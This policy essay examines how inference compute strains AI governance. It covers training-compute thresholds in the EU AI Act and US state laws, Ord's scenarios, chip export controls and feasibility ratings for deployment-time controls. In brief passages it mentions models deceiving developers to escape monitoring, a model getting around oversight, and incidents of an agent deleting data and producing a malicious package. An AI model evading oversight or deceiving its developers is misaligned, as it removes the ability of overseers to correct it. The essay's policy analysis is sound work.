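Suppose a model has 100 billion active weights and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Inference takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so it matches the training total after 45 trillion tokens, three times the number used in training. CoreWeave's system, which generated 441,740 tokens a second with a different model, would need just over three years to produce that many. Ten such systems would need about four months. The example model falls just below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and customers' use of the model does not count towards that threshold.

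The formula for inference leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the context grows. In an illustrative model with 80 layers and an attention width of 10,000, it would roughly double the computation per token at a context of 142,000 tokens, the median input in AgentX. Agents could then match the computation used in training after processing about 21 trillion tokens. Some newer models have forms of attention that need less computation, so the increase would be smaller for them.

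*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law article by Pistillo and co-authors, says that total inference can exceed training by several orders of magnitude when a model has many users. Developers can plan for this by training a smaller model on more data. It can match a larger model trained on less, and each token costs less to produce. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* calls this overtraining. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far more than would minimise the cost of training alone. Overtraining uses more training computation to reach the same ability, so a developer who expects heavy use may cross a training-compute threshold sooner.

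### Replacing training with inference

A developer can also make the opposite trade, by training less and spending more each time the model runs. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts from which a program picks the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would solve it 63% of the time with 100 attempts, and 95% of the time with 300. But this is only useful if a person or program can recognise the correct attempt. A program can run code or check a proof, but there is no comparable test for a business plan. If the chance of success on each attempt is practically zero, even thousands of attempts won't help.

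Developers can use more computation at inference to make up for less in training, and this substitution goes furthest in mathematics and programming. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference per request can replace about 99% of the training computation, after which performance usually levels off. In maths and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much inference can make up for cutting training computation by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. These figures are rough because the experiments behind them were not designed to measure this substitution.

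Results on GPQA Diamond, the science exam, fit the lower end of this range. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the AI risk research institute MIRI, compares models whose training computation differed tenfold. To score 70%, the models with more training needed 111,300 tokens and those with less needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. If the models with less training had about a third as many weights, they would use only about 4.5 times as much inference computation to reach that score.

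Fast decode chips make this exchange more practical. At 53 tokens a second, writing 111,300 tokens in sequence takes 35 minutes, and writing 1.6 million takes more than eight hours. At 750 tokens a second, writing 1.6 million takes about 36 minutes, so a customer who would not wait eight hours for the weaker model might use it on a fast chip. Running many attempts in parallel, however, depends mainly on cheap throughput.

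### Ord's two scenarios

The fullest theory of what spending on deployment means for governments is in Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), an October report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. It revises *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay Ord published with Forethought in February. Both versions start from reports that larger runs of pre-training, the long first stage of training, were bringing only modest gains, possibly because developers were short of good data. More of the growth in computation would then go to inference, either during a model's training or after its release.

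If the growth comes at deployment, training thresholds become less effective. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. Under the February essay's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to adding 0.7 to the exponent of training compute, so four such increases raise it from 24 to 26.8. However, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that an exchange that large works only in maths and coding, and that on most other tasks the model would level off at roughly the performance of one trained with 10²⁶ operations.

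Stolen weights would also matter less. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which may be most of the total cost if a model needs 100 times as much inference per task. For the same reason, open-weight models would be less useful to ordinary users and less dangerous if misused.

Ord expects each tenfold increase in inference to raise the cost of running a system by up to ten times, so the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. With a hundredfold increase, the same chips could run only 1% as many copies. The developer therefore could not immediately earn large profits to spend on chips for more copies. This might give researchers time to study the system, and governments time to see it demonstrated, before it changed the economy.

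Inference can also take place in many smaller data centres, so a government watching the largest sites would learn less about who has the most capable systems. Performance would vary more between users too, because those with more money could buy better answers.

An appendix to both versions explains who has most reason to use inference heavily. If deployment accounts for most of a developer's computation, using ten times as much inference per request raises the total nearly tenfold, while spending ten times as much computation on training raises it only about threefold, because the larger model has about three times as many weights to run. But someone who wants an answer to one question could generate trillions of tokens before inference used as much computation as training. Extreme inference therefore suits rare, valuable tasks. The October version adds that it could also suit someone who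 has stolen a model and needs help with a single weapon.

If developers instead use the extra inference during training, it may feed back into stronger models. A model that thinks for a long time can produce better text for its successor to learn from. Ord also describes a loop that DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go:

1. The model plays against itself, using a search through thousands of possible moves to improve its choices.
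2. A further round of training teaches the model to predict the results of that search, so it plays better without searching.
3. The improved model plays with the search again, which makes the combination stronger still.

Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Go has clear rules and a definite winner, and Ord is unsure whether the same loop would work for language models. The October version adds that nobody had yet seen an AI company succeed with it.

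The revision softened several of the main claims:

| Subject | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance through training thresholds | Inference at deployment would "derail" it | It would "potentially undermine" it |
| Heading of the part on thresholds | "Breaking the strategy" | "Complicate the strategy" |
| Importance of stolen and open weights | Reduced | "Somewhat" reduced |
| Growth from the training loop | Possibly "explosive" | Possibly "more rapid" |

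The October version also says that the weaker link between training and ability is not necessarily a reason to abandon thresholds. Developers can use extra inference with large models as well as small ones, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with a lot of training. This is a good reason for the softer wording. A threshold can still cover the leading systems while missing smaller models that match the leaders of a year or two earlier. The revision also makes a more pessimistic claim, that export controls and checks on cloud customers would probably do less to control the spread of AI.

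### When inference gets cheap

Much of the reassuring part of Ord's argument depends on inference being expensive. Suppose the first human-level system costs $5,000 an hour to run, 100 times the wage of a person paid $50 an hour. If its price fell 13-fold a year, the average rate in Roodman's data, it would cost the same as the person in just under two years. At the 75-fold rate Roodman found for new levels of performance, it would take about 13 months. Researchers could still learn a lot in that time, but legislation can take longer, as the EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act.

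If chips' performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, it would take more than 11 years to close the hundredfold gap through better hardware alone. But if Nvidia's 35-fold saving for Vera Rubin applied to this system, the cost would fall from $5,000 an hour to about $143 in one hardware generation.

The limit on copies would also ease, though more slowly. If the world's capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would make up for a hundredfold increase in inference per task in about three years. Demand from other users could make this take longer.

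The cost of running a stolen model depends partly on who has access to cheap inference hardware. If anyone can rent it, a thief's running costs fall along with everyone else's, and securing the weights becomes more important again. If only the developer and a few cloud companies have it, the thief has to use older GPUs and pay much more per token. A thief could not easily use the most specialised designs in either case, because a large model fills several Groq racks, and Taalas would have to manufacture a chip with the stolen model built in.

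Cheap inference strengthens Ord's point about thresholds because more developers can afford to run a model below the threshold for long enough to match one above it.

### Inference within training and research

The split between inference at deployment and inference in training is less clear in practice, because in reinforcement learning a model generates the attempts that it then learns from. Suppose the model generates *k* tokens for every token that the developer trains on. Generation takes 2*Nk* operations and the update takes 6*N*, so generation's share of the total is

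2*Nk* ÷ (2*Nk* + 6*N*) = *k* ÷ (*k* + 3)

Generation accounts for 25% of the compute if the developer uses every token once, 50% if it keeps one token in three, and 80% if it keeps one in twelve. GPUs decode inefficiently, so generation probably takes an even larger share of the time, and fast decode chips could speed up much of this stage.

Training after pre-training used to be a minor part of the total computation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation. The largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. A year later, according to reports that Ord cites, xAI used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, so counting only pre-training would miss about half the total. But Ord observes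 that the extra computation, roughly 10²⁶ operations, does not seem to have improved Grok 4 very much. Counting both stages would measure the computation xAI used more accurately, but might not be a better guide to what the model can do.

Heim and Koessler's other reasons have held up better. The scaling laws that link computation to performance describe pre-training. Many companies also fine-tune the same model, so measuring every version would be a lot of work.

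Inference also contributes to new models when a developer's own researchers use agents. The tokens an agent uses to debug an experiment don't count towards the training compute of the resulting model. This uncounted work has been growing quickly at OpenAI, and faster chips would speed up the coding, though not necessarily the experiments.

Ord warns that a company could greatly improve its best models without anyone outside knowing, because the EU threshold requires oversight only once a model is on the EU market. Ansari cites Pistillo's different reading, that the EU AI Act covers models companies use internally, with only narrow exceptions. Ansari notes that even on that reading, the practical duties for internal inference are undeveloped. A regulator might know that a model exists but not how many copies of it are working on its successor.

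### The dispute over thresholds

Supporters of training-compute thresholds mostly defend them as an easily applied first filter. Heim and Koessler accept that training computation is only a crude proxy for risk, because it is imperfectly linked to the model's error rate, the error rate to the model's abilities, and those abilities to the harm it could do. They value it because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a cloud company can verify it without seeing confidential details. Thresholds also spare small firms, since Heim and Koessler estimate that training with 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and with 10²⁶ about $70 million. Total inference computation lacks the most useful of these properties, that it can be estimated in advance, because nobody knows the total until customers have used the model.

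Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to decide which models to examine, then test those models' abilities to decide what precautions to require. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats a threshold as a way to select models for further scrutiny. It discusses counting inference compute too, but argues that this is probably impractical because developers rarely publish the data.

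Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability. Aya 23 8B, for instance, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many weights. Hooker also cites estimates that techniques applied after training, including some that use extra inference, bring gains of 5 to 20 times, which a count of training compute leaves out. A threshold for one model is also of little use for judging a system in which several models and tools work together, as agents do. Hooker adds that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

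Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. The two sides agree on many of the facts and disagree mainly about how serious a mistake would be. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if crossing a threshold only means registering a model, an error just gives some company unnecessary paperwork. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but a weaker one to the concern that inference lets a capable model stay below the threshold, where nobody examines it.

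A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Hooker proposes a threshold that moves with the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. But if it tracked training computation alone, it would rise as training runs grew, and more small models that use heavy inference would fall below it, so the index would have to cover them.

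Pistillo and Villalobos would instead count inference too, by converting unusually heavy inference per request into an equivalent amount of training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that used 1,000 times the normal inference would count as one trained with 10²⁶. They admit that this would be hard to enforce in maths and coding, where even much smaller models could qualify and hundreds of such models already exist.

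*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests counting all the computation used in a model's development and deployment, and having cloud companies report when inference passes a set level above the training total. It acknowledges that this is more intrusive, because cloud companies would have to learn what their customers were doing. A running total would also measure popularity more than ability. The example model would reach 45 trillion tokens by answering enough simple questions. A single request that used 10 million tokens, 10,000 times the usual 1,000, would add less than a millionth of that total but might be far more dangerous.

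In the February version of his argument, Ord makes a more basic objection to counting inference towards thresholds, which are meant to identify dangerous objects, not dangerous uses. If inference counted, the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord instead proposes a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. A developer could still work out in advance whether a model was covered, but the boundary would be less clear.

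By 2026, critics were treating the weakness as established. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways around a training threshold: inference scaling; distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output; and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pre-training. Ansari still keeps training thresholds as a necessary first screen and argues for separate controls at deployment.

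Proposals for international agreements have moved only slightly in this direction. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four set numerical thresholds, with outright bans starting at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ training operations. Two of those four treat computation after pre-training separately. Three also limit how many operations a second a group of chips can perform. Such a limit could cover chips that only run models, but Groq's chips might count for less under it than GPUs that generate tokens much more slowly.

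## What laws and export rules count

At the end of 2026, the main AI laws cover a model based on how much computation its developer used to train it. American export rules first restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. Since December 2024 they have also restricted memory based on its bandwidth, and a November 2026 rule covers running models as well as training them.

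### Four laws with a training trigger

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act. These include the number of business and individual users, so wide use can help bring a model under these duties.

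Three American states set the trigger ten times higher. State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* gives the same two numbers for New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its law as closely mirroring the other two. The Illinois deadline in the table comes from the engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed.

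| Law | Training trigger (operations) | Revenue trigger | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | none | "without undue delay" |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | 72 hours |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of a model, by default every three months. Illinois goes further than the others by requiring a yearly independent audit (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

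The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only a few models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts cited in the article expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Whether the thresholds ignore inference

Ansari calls the EU Act, the revoked American executive order and a British code of practice "silent" on inference. This is correct for customers' use of a model, which the state laws don't cover either.

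The claim is less accurate for inference during development. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, much of which can be inference. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and the same again on reinforcement learning, and trains on one in twelve of the tokens the model generates. Generation then takes 80% of the reinforcement learning operations, or 4.8 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the law covers the model. If generation were not counted, the total would be 7.2 × 10²⁵ and the law would not apply. A recital in the EU Act similarly counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

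The revenue trigger follows deployment more closely, since AI companies earn much of their money by selling tokens. At September's average price of 68 cents per million tokens, a developer would have to sell about 735 trillion tokens to earn $500 million. If prices fell 13-fold, it could sell 13 times as many before reaching that revenue. But revenue matters only once the developer has crossed the training threshold. A cloud company that fills a data centre with decode chips to run other companies' open-weight models has no duties under SB 53, because the law applies to whoever trained the model.

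California will review these definitions every year, starting with recommendations from its Department of Technology by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Training computation meets both criteria better than inference computation.

### What developers must do after release

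SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model or a substantially changed version. A large developer must also follow a published safety framework. The framework must cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company and the risk that a model gets around oversight. This partly addresses Ord's concern about secret internal use, but the law does not require the company to report how many copies are running or how much computation they use.

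The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. On the published facts, neither the deletion at PocketOS nor the malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 would clearly have required a report.

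The catastrophic risks include cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law does not define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether giving a person two seconds to object would count.

### Human oversight under Article 14

The EU Act deals with human oversight directly, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

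- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output and remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

These oversight measures must suit each system's risks, autonomy and context. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

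Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum speed for a system, whereas EU rules on automated trading require alerts within five seconds. A regulator could still argue that people cannot effectively oversee a system whose decisions take effect before anyone can read them. The requirement to stop in a safe state is hard for agents to meet partway through a task.

The rule closest to an approval gate covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Faster chips would not shorten that check. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, so a provider could probably rely on automated monitors for routine cases if people could still intervene.

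None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even then, Article 14 will not cover most coding agents, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use.

### Proposals in Congress

Three American proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the federal government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, so the power to block would be its main effect on deployment. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

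The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would affect how companies run agents more directly, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer that had to pay for the damage when its agent broke into another company's systems would have a reason to slow the agent down or monitor it better, however much computation was used in training. The Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

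### How export rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, uses two measures of arithmetic. They date from an October 2023 rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations a second × bits per operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

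Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second. Multiplying that by the eight-bit length gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with many small, efficient chips. The controls cover almost any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 2,400, and those with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 if their performance density is at least 3.2.

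Nvidia designed the H20, its chip for China, to stay just below both limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but higher memory bandwidth. The table applies the earlier calculation for a 70 GB model to several chips.

| Chip or limit | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB a second) | Most tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 48 |
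| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 57 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 69 |
| Limit in the January 2026 rule | 21,000 | 6.5 | 93 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 114 |

The H20 could generate text about a fifth faster than the H100 for a single user. But its weaker arithmetic means that prefill, the processing of the prompt, could take up to 6.7 times as long. By the same calculation, about 37 users batched in one pass would use all of the H20's arithmetic capacity, compared with nearly 300 on an H100. The H20 therefore suits small batches with long histories better than large batches of short requests.

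### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025, the American government changed its export criteria for finished chips. Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might be used in a Chinese supercomputer, but the new criteria also covered the features that make a chip good at decode.

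The restriction did not last. In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. The Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that China could buy the much stronger H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences, but would now decide case by case. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB a second. It also has several conditions:

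- The total computing power that China receives from a product may be at most half of what American customers have received.
- An American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test samples from each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen the customers who use the chips remotely.
- Buyers that rent out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

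The last condition concerns training, but the rule also mentions inference among the services that the buyer has to control.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

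By then, most of the resistance came from Beijing. The United States had licensed up to about 100,000 chips per company, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips may have ended up there because American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, while Beijing does not count it as the mainland.

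Nvidia said on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping them. It gave no reason. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, $2.4 billion would pay for about 70,000 chips. So either Nvidia sold most of the reported 600,000 at another time, or it has not yet counted them as sales, or the report overstates their number. If the number is right, the chips would add roughly 30% to the computing power that Epoch AI's estimates imply for China at the end of 2025.

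### Chips with on-chip memory

The January rule counts only bandwidth to DRAM, which is memory outside the processor, so it leaves out the on-chip SRAM that Groq and Cerebras use. A Groq 3 chip has about 23 times the bandwidth the rule allows, but none of it counts under this definition.

Such chips can still need a licence because of how much arithmetic they can do. Groq's first chip performs 750 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 6,000. According to its summary, the January rule also limits the easier review to chips already on sale in the United States at the time, and Groq 3 was not yet on sale there. A sale of Groq 3 chips to China would therefore probably face a presumption of refusal if their TPP is above the limit.

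A manufacturer could, however, design a chip to avoid the arithmetic limit. Writing 1,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model takes

2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 140 trillion operations a second

At eight bits, that gives the whole system a TPP of 1,120, below the lowest limit of 1,600. The 140 Groq-sized chips needed to hold the model would share this work, so each could have very little arithmetic power. The system would be slow at prefill and expensive for each user, but it could run a few agents very fast without any controlled chips.

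A rule for chip factories might catch some of these designs. Under the rule, in force since January 2025, an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is presumed to need a licence. One way to rebut the presumption was to show that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. SRAM normally uses six transistors per bit, so 500 MB of it takes about 24 billion transistors, not counting the circuits that do arithmetic. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption.

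### Memory as a separate control

Since December 2024, BIS has also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a component if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB a second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that limit, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The control does not apply to memory packaged with a processor, which falls under the rules for the processor, so it mainly affects Chinese companies that want to build their own chips.

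The HBM control directly affects decode speed. Huawei responded by developing its own HBM. In September 2025 it announced two versions of its Ascend 950 chip, one for prefill with 1.6 TB a second of memory bandwidth and one for decode and training with 4 TB a second. The faster version would match the H20's bandwidth and have half that of Nvidia's B200.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also run its agents on chips in another country. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips from someone else.

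*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in force since 19 November, largely closes the remote-access gap. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Because BIS considers the risk of smuggling through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil high, the rule also requires licences for shipments to those countries, with an exception for American companies.

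BIS justifies the rule by citing the danger of "training or running" advanced models. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), BIS's January 2025 guidance for cloud companies focused on customers who trained a model and took the weights away. The new rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products or posts, so it treats some kinds of inference as harmless.

The threshold for significant computing power is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H200s. Running at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, these chips would need just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. But they would draw about a megawatt, which was enough to run roughly 4,400 agents in Artificial Analysis's test of H200s. The limit therefore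 restricts frontier training much more than inference.

The threshold also measures only arithmetic. A data centre could stay below it with about 760 H200s or 333 B200s, but the H200s would have 37% more total memory bandwidth.

BIS adds up the chips in separate data centres only if the centres are linked, meaning that they share resources and work as a unit. Training a large model generally requires such links, but running separate agents does not. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H200s in each of ten unconnected data centres and run about 40,000 agents. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 2027 and could still change how it adds up chips across sites.

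AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the research firm's work, reports that Chinese developers may now train models in China and run inference overseas. The firm also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them, so the rule's full effect is not yet visible.

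Morrison Foerster notes that the same rule also formally ended the export classification for advanced model weights, which a 2025 rule had introduced but BIS never enforced.

### China's capacity to run models

About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Stewart. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

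These figures do not show how many agents each country could run, because that also depends on the model. Epoch AI estimates that the same hardware could run at least 30 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on Claude Fable 5. If Chinese companies ran only the DeepSeek model and American companies ran only Fable, China could run about four times as many agents as the United States with one-seventh of its computing power. China's agents would be weaker, however, and American companies could also run the DeepSeek model. The estimate also assumes that Chinese chips can run as many agents per unit of computing power as Nvidia's can.

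Chinese chips already run some inference workloads. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek, the Ascend 950 handles substantial live traffic for the company's V4.1 Flash model. This shows that the chip works for a commercial service, but not how many are in use or what each token costs.

Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip drew as much power as an H100, that would be about 1.2 million chips, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. But newer chips draw more power than the H100, and the two estimates cover different periods.

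### Tighter or looser limits on inference chips

The main argument for tighter limits is that most of the harms BIS lists, such as cyber-espionage and disinformation, come from running a model. A state that already has a capable open-weight model needs decode capacity more than another training run. Inference chips also help train models through reinforcement learning. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, supports tighter limits on more general grounds, saying in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule will help protect America's lead in AI.

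Kessler defended the H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to improve Huawei's. Limits on inference also affect far more ordinary business than limits on training, since banks, hospitals and online shops all need to run models. Foreign data centres lose customers, and some of the capacity that a limit removes would have run automated monitors.

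The events of 2026 weaken both arguments. Beijing held back chips that Washington had approved, so permission to sell did little to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, and a tighter limit on the H200 would have removed little of the capacity that China gained. While Beijing restricts imports, China's inference capacity probably depends more on Huawei's supply of memory and manufacturing, on smuggled chips and on what Chinese companies can rent abroad. If Beijing released the chips in Hong Kong, the American limit on finished chips would matter much more.

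## Feasibility studies of controls at deployment

A government that wants to regulate how companies run models, as well as how they train them, needs controls that work on a stream of requests. Ansari's *Beyond Training* lists twenty such controls and rates how close each is to practical use. Most of the technology already exists, largely because companies needed it to bill customers and share out capacity.

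### Twenty controls and their ratings

Six of the controls monitor what a system is doing, seven verify that reports of its activity are true, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates their readiness on a four-point scale: already in production at a major provider, needing two to three years of integration work, needing five to ten years of research, or an idea that nobody has built. The ratings draw on academic papers and on documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by May 2026. Ansari searched the documentation by keyword instead of reading it all, since Amazon's guide alone has about 4,800 pages.

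Fifteen of the twenty controls got the top rating, which means only that a product exists. Ansari also assesses each control against four kinds of adversary (the model's developer, the company that runs it, a user, and someone who fine-tunes it) at three levels of capability. Thirteen controls are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a highly capable one. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own systems.

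Three controls get a partial rating against such a state: attestation, cryptographic signatures on agents' tool calls, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari reasons that the state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state that wants agents for espionage does not need customers.

Ansari assigned all the ratings, and a second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven controls. They agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. This gives a weighted kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so few controls, changing a single rating would move the score by about 0.13. Nobody independently checked the ratings of how well the controls work against adversaries, although the more important conclusions depend on them.

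### Usage accounting and customer identification

In usage accounting, the provider that serves the model records how many tokens each request reads and writes. All four providers return this record with the response, so they could keep a running total for each customer that is only seconds out of date. Many small requests are not a problem, because the provider adds them up.

A customer's total token count reveals little about what the customer is doing. A customer whose model attempts a hard problem 1,000 times, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, uses 10 million tokens, and so does a shop whose chatbot answers 10,000 questions at 1,000 tokens each. Tokens are also a poor measure of computation. At two operations per active weight, a token from a model with 100 billion active weights takes 20 times as many operations as one from GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 5 billion. A regulator who wanted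 to limit inference computation would therefore also need to know the model's number of active weights, which many developers keep secret.

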